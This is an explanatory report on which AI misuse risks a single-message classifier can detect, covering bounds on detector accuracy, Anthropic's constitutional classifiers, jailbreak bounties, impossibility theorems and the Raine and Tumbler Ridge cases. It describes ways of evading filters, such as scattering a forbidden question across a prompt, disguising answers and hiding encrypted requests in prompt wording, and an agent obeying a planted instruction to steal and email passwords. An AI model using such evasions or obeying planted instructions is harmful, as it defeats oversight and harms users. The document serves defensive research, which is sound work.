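# Which AI risks can be detected in a single message

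## What a message classifier sees, and how to test whether a risk is visible to it

A message classifier is a program that reads text entering or leaving a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and scores how likely the text is to do harm. When the score passes a threshold, the service blocks the text, replaces it with a refusal or sends it to a human reviewer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes two layers of protection around a typical AI agent, meaning a model that can take actions as well as write. One is the model's own safety training, which people have found many ways to get around. The other is a separate monitor that reads the agent's traffic, and the simplest monitors filter its inputs and outputs.

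Many message classifiers judge each message alone. This works for some harms but cannot work for others, often for reasons that have little to do with the classifier's quality. A request for a nerve gas recipe is alarming in any context. But a command to delete a database can be routine or disastrous depending on which database it reaches, and the command may not include that information. So before asking how accurate a classifier is, it helps to ask whether the information needed to identify the harm is in the message, in other messages, in the system around the model, in the model's training data, or in what a person does with the answer.

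### One request, followed through an assistant

An employee might ask an AI assistant with access to the company's email and shared files to write to the finance team, tell them the project deadline is tonight, and ask them to open the attached form before they go home. A classifier can read this request before the model runs. The model then writes a draft and a tool call, which is a structured instruction to another program. Here, it tells the mail server to send the draft to eleven addresses. A second classifier can read both the draft and the tool call before anything is sent. The mail server then returns a confirmation, which becomes new input to the model, as would the contents of any file or web page the task required.

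A message boundary is any point where text enters or leaves the model and a program can inspect it. A per-message classifier scores the text crossing that boundary once, without access to other messages or the outside world.

Some of these classifiers read only the prompt, which makes them fast because nobody has to run the model first. But *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out that a prompt-only classifier has no answer to judge, so it has to reject every prompt that could elicit a harmful answer from any model. It will therefore block people whose questions the model would have refused or answered harmlessly.

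A classifier that reads only the response has the model's actual output but not the question, so it can't tell whether "Yes, the second one works faster" is about painkillers or poisons. An exchange classifier resolves such cases by reading the prompt and response together. For requests for weapons instructions, the exchange contains most of the relevant text. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma both label prompts and responses against a fixed list of harm categories.

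Models produce text a fragment at a time. A service can hold back the whole answer until a classifier has scored it, or it can show the text as it is produced and have a small classifier score the unfinished answer at a few checkpoints. With checkpoints, the user may see some harmful text before the service stops the answer.

All of these programs read text at one moment. None of them reads:

- Earlier sessions. The employee may have asked yesterday who in finance approves large payments.
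- Other accounts. Five accounts can each ask for one piece of something that no single account ever requests whole.
- Permissions. The tool call that sends an email has the same wording whether the assistant can write only to colleagues or to anyone in the world.
- The real state of the target system, such as whether a backup exists, or whether the "old" folder is still in use.
- Training data. If someone corrupted the material a model learned from, an answer that follows from the corruption can look like any other answer.
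- What the user does next. A lawyer can look up a citation before filing it, or just file it.

An operator could add some of this information to the classifier's input, such as the account's history or the list of permissions. This is often a good idea, but the program is then no longer a per-message classifier, and someone has to build the system that fetches the history.

### Three wider kinds of control

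A trajectory is the ordered record of one conversation or one agent run, including tool calls and their results. A trajectory-level control reads many messages together, within one run or across linked accounts. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by which part of the record it reads, how often it runs, and how it turns what it reads into a score. A per-message classifier is the narrowest such monitor, because it reads only one message at a time. A wider view helps when harm develops over many messages, as in one of their example runs. An agent drafts a password-stealing email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and emails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. Flagging the run at message 1 would have stopped it before anything had gone wrong, and by message 71 the data had already left.

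Trajectory-level controls can also use milder measures than blocking. TrajSafe, the monitor in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026), follows a conversation as it unfolds and can add instructions to the assistant's context. Depending on the conversation so far, it may do nothing or tell the assistant to probe the user's purpose, steer its answer elsewhere or refuse.

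An environment-level control limits what the system can reach or change, whatever anybody types. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, an entry in the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's (OWASP) list of security risks, recommends typical measures such as caps on how many requests one source can make, timeouts on resource-intensive operations, minimal access rights, and a sandbox that prevents the model from reaching the network or internal services. Backups are also environment-level controls. A network block has a great advantage over a classifier because it works even if nobody recognises that a message is dangerous.

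Organisational controls are human rules, duties and decisions. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* lists several: people check important answers against trusted outside sources, and the company trains reviewers not to simply trust the machine and tells users what the system is unreliable at. Other organisational controls include vetting data suppliers and setting a rule for who must act when a classifier flags a message.

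Some controls fit more than one category. A rule that the assistant cannot email more than ten people until a manager approves is both a permission and a human decision. The information a control needs, and who or what supplies it, matter more than its category.

### The paired-case test

A quick way to test whether a per-message classifier can't detect a risk is to write down exactly what the classifier would read and ask whether the same text could appear in both a harmful case and a harmless one. If it could, the classifier has no basis for treating the two cases differently, so it will either block both or allow both.

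The employee's email is one such pair, because the same text can be office routine when a real project manager sends it with a real form attached, or phishing when an intruder who has taken over the manager's account sends it with a file that installs malicious software. A marketing department and a fraudster can likewise ask for the same persuasive message with the same link at the bottom.

The second example involves no persuasion. An engineer keeps a test copy of a customer database and clears it every Friday with a one-line command that deletes the customer table. Test copies usually mirror the live system, including its table names, so the company would lose its customer records if the engineer ran the same command while connected to the live system. The command's text doesn't show which system the engineer is connected to.

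Whether a risk is visible depends on what the classifier reads, so the test has to be repeated for each kind of input. Pramod and colleagues took 947 combinations of office-style tasks and planted instructions, each cut off just after the agent received a tool result containing the planted text. From each, they had a model write continuations in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction and one in which it refused and finished the user's task, so the incoming text was the same in the harmful and harmless cases. Monitors that scored the content of the conversation did barely better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.52. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.) Monitors that judged the agent's action reached 0.99. A classifier could therefore tell these cases apart by the agent's action but not by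 the incoming text. Monitors would probably score below 0.99 against real attacks, since one model wrote all the continuations and, as the researchers warn, real adversaries are more inventive than a benchmark.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) made an early and forceful case for the idea behind the test in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that phishing emails are just regular emails. The malicious content is in the web page or the attachment, which the model never receives, so the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. They find the same pattern in biology, where most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns synthetic biology in general, and in disinformation, where a propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories accurately and add the misleading frame afterwards. They conclude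 that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

The argument is about the model itself, which usually has access to the whole conversation. It applies more strongly to a classifier that has only one message.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and so is copyrighted text that a model reproduces from memory. Their essay at first also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, until a reader objected that the request does not show whether the subject consented. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed and moved the example to the harms that depend on context. They added that many developers refuse to generate any nudes at all and that this is a reasonable tradeoff, whereas refusing all emails would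 be hard to justify. A risk that fails the paired-case test can therefore still be blocked at the message boundary if the operator is willing to block the matching harmless request too, but the loss from doing so varies greatly between kinds of request.

Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system, and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the phishing argument. A stronger objection is that the text of a message can reveal its context. A marketer pastes in a product name and an unsubscribe line, while a fraudster asks for a message that sounds like the bank's security team and gets the reader to reveal a password. An engineer's command often includes a server name with "test" in it. Narayanan and Kapoor come close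 to conceding this in a footnote, where they say that judging an account with hundreds of queries is far easier than judging each query separately, because there is much more evidence. If hundreds of queries together reveal a purpose, some of them probably reveal a little of it on their own.

So one hand-picked pair proves less than it seems to. It shows that harmful and harmless messages overlap. It doesn't show by how much.

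### How much a classifier could catch

The size of the overlap has a standard measure, the total variation distance, and it sets a ceiling on every possible classifier. Imagine two enormous piles, one of all the harmful messages a service receives and one of all the harmless ones. Pick any group of messages, say "everything that mentions a password", and compare its share of the first pile with its share of the second. Now search over every conceivable group for the one where the two shares differ most. That largest difference is the total variation distance. It is 0 when the piles have the same make-up and 1 when no message occurs in both. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, writes it as

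TV(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where P and Q are the two distributions, A is any group of texts, and "sup" means the largest value over all such groups.

The ceiling follows in two steps. A classifier with a fixed threshold flags some group of messages. Its recall is that group's share of the harmful pile, and its false-positive rate is the same group's share of the harmless pile. Recall minus false-positive rate is therefore one of the differences in the search, and it cannot exceed the largest:

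recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV.

This bound applies regardless of how the classifier works, its size or the amount of its training data. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, state it for monitors of any kind and say it covers everything the monitor receives, including reference records. Extra input can raise the bound, but better analysis of the same input cannot.

If the distance is 0.2 and the operator tolerates a false-positive rate of 1%, recall can be at most 21%, the sum of the two. Recall would reach that limit if, for example, 21% of phishing requests and 1% of honest email requests contained some telltale phrase and the two groups were otherwise alike. Flagging the phrase would then miss about four in five phishing requests, and no classifier reading the same text could catch more at that false-positive rate.

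A smaller share of this classifier's flags are correct when harmful messages are rare. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, it catches 210, misses 790 and flags 9,990 harmless ones, so about one flag in fifty is correct.

Much of the recent work on this limit comes from an argument about whether software can tell AI-written prose from human prose. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a detector with 90% recall at a 1% false-positive rate needs a distance of at least 0.89, so the two kinds of text must hardly overlap. They also derived a cap on AUC, which is 0.68 at a distance of 0.2. They stressed that an adversary can shrink the distance by imitating the harmless side. This applies directly to misuse, since a fraudster who learns that a phrase triggers the filter will drop it. The traces that the objection to Narayanan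 and Kapoor relies on are therefore largest in the messages of people who aren't trying to hide.

Garland, writing about students wrongly accused of using AI, adds that the harmless group is never uniform. Some students write much like a machine, and a detector that catches much AI text must wrongly flag many of them. A cyberattack classifier has the same problem with security professionals, whose daily questions resemble an attacker's. By Garland's inequality for subgroups, a group's false-positive rate is at least the recall minus the distance between that group's messages and the harmful ones. If the distance is 0.2 and the classifier catches 80% of attacks, it would also flag at least 60% of the professionals' messages. An average false-positive rate across all users would not show this.

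Reading more messages at once raises the limit on how accurate a classifier can be. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) showed that if single samples from two sources differ at all in distribution, the distance between batches approaches 1 exponentially fast as the batches grow. The number of samples needed for reliable detection is on the order of one over the square of the single-sample distance, so a distance of 0.2 requires about 25 samples, up to a constant factor. This is the mathematical case for trajectory-level control, but it assumes independent samples. Messages in a conversation depend on each other, which can make detection harder or easier. Ten rewordings of one question add little information, but ten different questions that are each common among harmless users can form a combination those users almost never produce.

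The 0.2 in these examples is illustrative. Sadasivan and colleagues say it is extremely challenging to estimate the true distance between text distributions from a finite sample, because the number of possible texts is astronomical. The inequality is most useful for asking what kind of failure a poor classifier represents.

### No signal, weak signal and missed signal

A classifier that catches few harmful messages may be failing for any of three reasons, and they call for different repairs.

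A message may contain no signal of the risk, even in principle. The distance between harmful and harmless messages is zero when each message is equally common in both groups. The Friday delete command comes close to this if engineers type the same line on the test copy and, by mistake, on the live system. Spending money on a better classifier is a waste in this case. The remedy is to establish which system the command will reach, for instance by giving the assistant credentials that open only the test copy.

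The signal may be weak, with a distance that is above zero but small. Requests for persuasive emails probably belong here, since some fraudsters reveal their intent in the request. A per-message classifier is worth running on such traffic as a first filter that takes little compute, or as one input to a monitor that combines weak evidence from across an account, but it is a poor basis for blocking people on its own.

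A classifier may also miss a signal that is present in the message. Pramod and colleagues note that the off-the-shelf guard models they tested had no category for an agent that obeys a planted instruction, so they had no label for even a blatant case. Cao and colleagues show how large such a gap can be in an experiment that didn't involve chat messages. They had AI agents write programs to play arcade games and handle office chores, along with checks meant to detect when something the program relied on had changed. Then they altered the environments so that programs failed. In the game Seaquest, the checks written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex missed 52% of the failures. The researchers then left the programs alone and added checks on other, randomly chosen statistics from the same execution records. Misses fell from 51% with one added check to under 4% with 32, which shows that the evidence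 was already in the records. Misses were also lower when the researchers told Codex that only its checks would call it back for repairs. In new programs, its checks then missed 6% of failures, compared with 69% without that information.

Test results alone can prove that a signal is present but not that it is absent. If a classifier sorts equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages with accuracy a, the distance must be at least 2a − 1, as Garland explains, so 75% accuracy proves a distance of at least 0.5. A classifier stuck at 50% may have been given identical piles, or it may simply be bad. Garland warns against inferring a small distance from a poor score unless there is reason to think the classifier is near the best possible. Showing that a signal is absent requires an argument about how the messages arise, which the paired-case test provides. For a whole category of risk, that argument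 must show that harmless twins are common as well as conceivable.

### The OWASP list

The best-known list of risks to run through this test is the OWASP Top 10 for applications built on large language models. OWASP released version 1.0 in August 2023 (Paganini, 2023, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!*) and announced the 2025 edition in November 2024 (OWASP, 2024). A 2026 revision has since reordered the ranking but kept prompt injection first, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The last two entries on the original list were overreliance and model theft (OWASP, *Top 10 for LLMs and Gen AI Apps 2023-24*). Manjesh S. compares the first two editions for the security company HackerOne in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025*, and reports that misinformation replaced overreliance and that model theft became part of unbounded consumption, the entry for excessive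 and uncontrolled use of a model.

Both mergers make sense to someone securing an application, but they group risks that differ greatly in how visible they are in a single message. Unbounded consumption now covers both a single oversized input, whose length any filter can measure, and copying a model by collecting its answers, where each request can look like ordinary use and only the volume reveals the copying. Misinformation covers both a false statement, which a fact-checking program might catch in the response, and the reader's misplaced trust in it. OWASP's *LLM09*, the original entry on overreliance, focused on that trust, describing people and systems that act on a model's output "without oversight or confirmation". Confirmation happens after the message is sent, so the message can't show whether anyone checked the answer.

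## Requests for weapons instructions: a risk largely visible in one exchange

A message classifier is most likely to succeed when someone asks a chatbot how to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Unlike a phishing email, weapons instructions are dangerous in themselves. A model can only provide them by writing them in its answer, and a program can check the answer before the user sees it.

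Even here, the paired-case test yields some identical exchanges with different intentions behind them. A chemist at a defence laboratory, for example, might ask for the same nerve agent synthesis as a terrorist, in the same words. But few people have a legitimate reason to ask, and a public chatbot can refuse all such requests with little effect on everyone else.

The attacker also needs a lot of help from the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has built classifiers for this risk. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) sets out what it would take for a chatbot to raise a novice to an expert's level. The answers have to be detailed and specific, and they have to be reliable because a novice can't check them. The model also has to help with nearly all of the many questions that come up along the way. One leaked answer is therefore rarely enough, and a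 novice has to get past the classifier repeatedly. This is why the researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get around a model's safeguards on most questions in a field.

Disguising a request can also make the model's answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4 a set of very hard science questions, first plainly and then through two jailbreaks that scramble the text. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. A novice using either jailbreak would get wrong answers to at least half the questions and wouldn't know which answers were wrong. However, the gap between the two jailbreaks suggests that somebody could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

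### Training a classifier from a written policy

The method starts from what Sharma and colleagues call a constitution, a plain-English list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, it lists purifying restricted chemicals as content to block and explaining high-school chemistry as content to allow. It includes allowed content to limit needless refusals.

A language model that was never trained to refuse then writes questions covering both lists, with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and they have a model invent new attacks. They train smaller language models on this collection and on harmless text from contractors to tell harmful text from harmless text. When the threat changes, they can edit the constitution and generate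 new data.

The 2025 system had two such classifiers. One read the prompt. The other read the answer as the model produced it and, after every token (a word or part of a word), estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the answer there.

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version, with rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but that version also refused far more ordinary requests than a real service could tolerate. Anthropic reports that a later, more practical version cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests and raised refusals on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic also reports that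 one universal jailbreak was found through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws.

The classifiers caught about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked and wrongly blocked roughly 0.4% of ordinary traffic. By the inequality in the previous section, the total variation distance between those attacks and that traffic is at least 0.94, so the two overlap very little. Very few risks in this report come close to that. But most of the traffic had nothing to do with chemistry, so the figure doesn't show how well the classifiers distinguish a weapons maker from a toxicologist.

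### Reading the prompt and the response together

When Cunningham and colleagues retested the two-classifier design, they found two general ways around it. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a long, harmless-looking prompt and have the model reassemble them. They could also get the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt, which worked because the output classifier checked answers without the prompt.

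The fix was a single exchange classifier, which checks the response in batches of tokens as the model generates it. To compare the designs, the researchers paid people to find universal jailbreaks for eight forbidden questions, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They recorded a high-risk failure when one attack got answers to more than five of the questions and a language model graded each of those answers as at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

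The older design had 13 high-risk failures in 695,000 queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000. The table also includes the two later systems and a 95% confidence interval for each rate, assuming that failures are independent.

| System | Queries by attackers | High-risk failures | Failures per 100,000 queries (95% interval) | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost, older design = 100 |
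|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 (1.0 to 3.2) | 0.073% | 100 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 (0.1 to 3.2) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 (0.3 to 2.1) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 (0.01 to 2.8) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The exchange classifier's failure rate is less than half the older design's, but its two failures are weak evidence of a real difference. The interval around its rate runs from about a twentieth of the older design's rate to well above that rate. If both designs were equally easy to break, the exchange classifier would still have two or fewer of the 15 failures about one time in four by chance. The real uncertainty is larger, because thousands of queries may come from one persistent person pursuing one idea.

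The evidence is stronger if the later systems are included. The three designs that read both sides of the exchange together had 8 high-risk failures in 993,000 queries, and a gap that favourable would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. This comparison is less controlled, however, because by then the researchers had newer classifiers, had replaced four of the eight questions and had changed the rewards.

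Part of the gain probably comes from reading both sides of the exchange. Cunningham and colleagues gave the exchange classifier no special training. They let their ordinary input classifier keep reading once the model began to answer. But the new system also differed from the older one in other ways. It used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to read the answers, instead of a smaller model. The two systems also protected different Claude models, though the researchers think this made little difference.

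The classifier can consider more than the latest question and answer. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as reading a response in its "full conversational context", which in a long chat would include earlier turns. In such a chat, it partly functions as a trajectory-level control.

### A cheap check on everything, a costly check on a few

Checking all traffic with a larger model increased the safeguard's compute use by 50%. The next system used two exchange classifiers in sequence. A small one checked all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to a larger one, which made the decision. The small classifier could flag too many exchanges because its false alarms led to a second check rather than a refusal. Together with other engineering improvements, this reduced compute use by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier.

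The final system replaced the small classifier with something cheaper still. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(W·ψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations, W the weights, b a constant and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Because the model has to compute its activations anyway, the probe adds almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues work out that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

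Training the probe raised a small version of the paired-case problem, because two answers can begin with the same harmless paragraph before one of them turns into a recipe. If each answer has a single label, ordinary training pushes the probe to score the shared paragraph at 50%, since it is labeled "harmful" in one case and "harmless" in the other. The researchers instead gave most weight to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest. The probe could then score the opening as harmless and learn from the text where the two answers differ. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it.

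On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attackers, the best probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with that classifier's than two separate classifiers' mistakes overlapped with each other, so combining the probe with the classifier worked better than using either alone. One possible reason is that a separate classifier has to interpret a disguised request on its own, while the probe reads the activations of a model that is already interpreting it. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which matters less for a first check than for a final one.

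In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them. The final score for an escalated exchange gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one high-risk failure, after 30 hours. Nobody found an attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions.

The researchers then ran the system in "shadow" mode on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring exchanges without blocking any. It flagged 0.05% of them. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the 2025 system's 0.38%, which is too generous because the 0.38% was an increase over what the model already refused, measured on different traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design, it refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The two systems in between refused even less than the final one.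 The big improvement from the last step was a reduction in computing, which Anthropic puts at about 1% of what is needed to run the model.

A flag rate of 0.05% is still impressively low. It means 500 flags in a million exchanges, so the false-positive rate can't be much above 0.05% even if every flag is wrong. But most of the flags may well be wrong. If ten exchanges in a million were real attempts to get weapons instructions, at least 490 of the 500 flags would be on innocent people's exchanges.

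### What the impossibility theorems assume

Some computer scientists have proved that filters of this kind cannot work in general. The proofs are sound, so how much they matter for weapons instructions depends on how well their assumptions fit that case.

One result in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem. If some programs behave in a certain way, such as like a virus, and others don't, no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether it does. A filter that must judge programs by their behaviour therefore faces an undecidable problem. This assumes that programs have unlimited memory and that the filter must never be wrong. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which are finite. It also concerns programs, while a weapons recipe is usually prose. The theorem is most relevant here when a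 prompt contains a procedure for unpacking a hidden request, because the filter may have to run the procedure to learn what the user wants. An exchange classifier avoids some of that difficulty because it also has the model's response to go on.

Their second result covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code a user describes, and that the user may be able to undo a code that the filter can't. It also assumes that a forbidden text remains forbidden in coded form if its reader can decode it. For any harmless sentence, some reversible code turns a forbidden text into exactly that sentence, and the user might know the code. A filter that forbids any text must therefore forbid every text.

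In practice an attacker has a harder job than the proof suggests. The code in the proof is built around a known forbidden text, which someone who needs the recipe doesn't have yet. Glukhov and colleagues concede that a real attacker would need a code that works without it. Text written in a general-purpose code tends to look encoded, and Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to block attempts to set one up. Glukhov and colleagues also say that their strict result doesn't cover checks that read input and output together, and that they didn't consider checks on a model's internal representations. The 2026 system uses both kinds of check, but a user can still split a forbidden goal across separate, permissible requests, which was their other objection.

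Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from the fact that a filter is usually much faster than the model it guards. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computing to solve. A standard one asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to square a number t times in a row, and extra computers don't speed this up.

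An ordinary prompt can be worded in many ways, so the choice of wording can carry a hidden message. Ball and colleagues describe an attack that encrypts a harmful request, locks the key in a puzzle and hides both in the wording of an innocent-looking prompt. The model recovers the hidden bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. A filter without time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

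The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide things in. It also assumes that the filter is significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's internals. Most importantly, the theorem shows only that *some* model behaves this way, and Ball and colleagues build one for the purpose. They admit that it may look contrived, but reply that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real ones. They point to a 2016 attack on the Ethereum blockchain that took more than $60 million through a flaw people had considered theoretical.

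Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that read both the prompt and the answer, including filters that run for longer than the model. In the theorem's setting, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. The theorem requires a kind of harm that the filter can't recognise by reading. They remark that output filters are "trivial to construct" when harm is easy to recognise, and their example of the hard case is a business plan that subtly steers a company away from certain clients. Instructions for a known weapon are much closer to the easy case, since an expert can check them against what the weapon requires. These theorems don't apply to the activation probe, because it reads the model's internals, but that doesn't prove it is safe.

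A theorem of this sort guarantees that a successful attack exists, but doesn't show how long it takes to find, how often it works or how good the answers are. A safeguard can still do a lot of good by making attacks slower to find, less reliable or less useful. The universal jailbreaks against the older design took 27 hours to find on average, while the one against the single exchange classifier took 100.

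Whether such delays are enough depends on the attacker. A hundred hours would probably stop most angry novices, but it is under three weeks' work for one employee of a state weapons programme. Whoever finds a universal jailbreak can also share it, so others don't have to repeat the work. The bounty results may also overstate the systems' strength. Specialists outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in sequence, although Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

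Slowing attackers down is more useful if someone notices their attempts. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it wants its classifiers against hacking to make the remaining ones "sufficiently slow and costly that we can detect and prevent them" before anyone uses them widely. It now keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks that span many requests. Glukhov and colleagues recommended much the same in 2023, when they argued for treating filtering as a security problem, with access controls and monitoring of users.

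### Research that could serve either purpose

For years Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and few harmless questions resembled them. With Fable 5, the company said it was "no longer certain" that this was enough. Models had become able to do real laboratory planning and design, and well-funded groups might want help with risky research that never mentions a weapon. At launch, Fable 5 therefore passed most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model.

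Harmless and dangerous requests often look alike across this wider range of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic parts of snake venom. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to allow many more harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results, and the number of biology requests going to the weaker model fell by about 85% in its tests. A more careful classifier could allow these requests because their text contained the evidence that they were harmless. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model because the same wording can serve a drug company or a weapons programme.

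Reading more of a user's messages doesn't always show whether they mean harm, either. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported for CNN that Anthropic had searched 30 days of activity and found about 35 research efforts that worried it. The users in its five published case studies were working scientists, and some of the work concerned bird flu and the family of viruses that includes smallpox. These users had got around the company's regional blocks and tried to hide what their research was for, which is more suspicious than asking about a virus, but Anthropic still couldn't be certain whether they meant harm. It now runs a verification programme for legitimate researchers, which gives life science professionals access to models with looser biology safeguards once it has confirmed who they are.

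## Warnings that were flagged and not acted on: Adam Raine and Tumbler Ridge

A weapons classifier can usually prevent harm by blocking the answer, but when someone writes about suicide or shooting people, blocking the answer may not make anyone safer. The service has to decide whether to offer help, read the person's other messages, close the account or tell someone. In two cases now in court, software reportedly flagged worrying messages months before anyone died.

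### Adam Raine

Adam Raine was a 16-year-old in California who began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later confided in it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. That August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The figures below are allegations from their *First Amended Complaint*.

Adam Raine's parents say that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image their son sent for self-harm, violence and sexual content. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, scoring 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%. The rate rose from two or three flagged messages a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts about a user between conversations, had recorded his age and that he called ChatGPT his "primary lifeline". The parents say that OpenAI's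 systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT refused requests for copyrighted text.

A score of 90% means that a message is very likely about self-harm, not that its writer has a 90% chance of attempting suicide. A novelist or a bereaved friend could write the same sentence. The growing number of flags is more worrying than any single flag, and a program could have detected the increase by counting each account's flags every week.

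But his use of ChatGPT was growing too. His parents say it rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, so the share of his messages that were flagged may hardly have changed. At 300 chats a day, 20 flags a week is about one in a hundred. A program that tracked the share might have detected nothing unusual, even though the count would have shown that a boy was writing about self-harm several times a day.

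The last image Adam Raine uploaded, on the night he died, scored 0% for self-harm, according to the complaint. In the same exchange, ChatGPT wrote that it knew what he was asking. ChatGPT could draw on the rest of the conversation, which would help explain the difference, though the image classifier may also have missed something visible in the picture.

The parents also cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, the model their son used. The model passed every test on self-harm instructions when testers asked one harmful question at a time, but it passed 73.5% of tests with several rounds of conversation. The longer tests may have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop. But on the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

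OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company told the court ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it.

The parents' figures and OpenAI's figure can both be right. A system that treats each message separately could easily give the same advice a hundred times. By then the advice probably does little, and it may be more useful to involve a trained person or a parent. Detecting that point requires a count of how often the advice has been given.

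How ChatGPT responds to a crisis depends partly on OpenAI's written policy. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required it to refuse self-harm content. Raine's parents say that new guidelines in May 2024 required it to encourage people to seek support, to offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". They argue that OpenAI made the change to keep people using the product. There is a reasonable case for continuing to talk, since a refusal could leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to, but continuing also makes it more important that a human finds out about the crisis.

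In early 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped the Raine case with about a dozen similar suits, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the litigation was still under way.

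### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed two members of her family, then six people at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. Ten days later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) was among the first reports that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT the previous June without telling the police.

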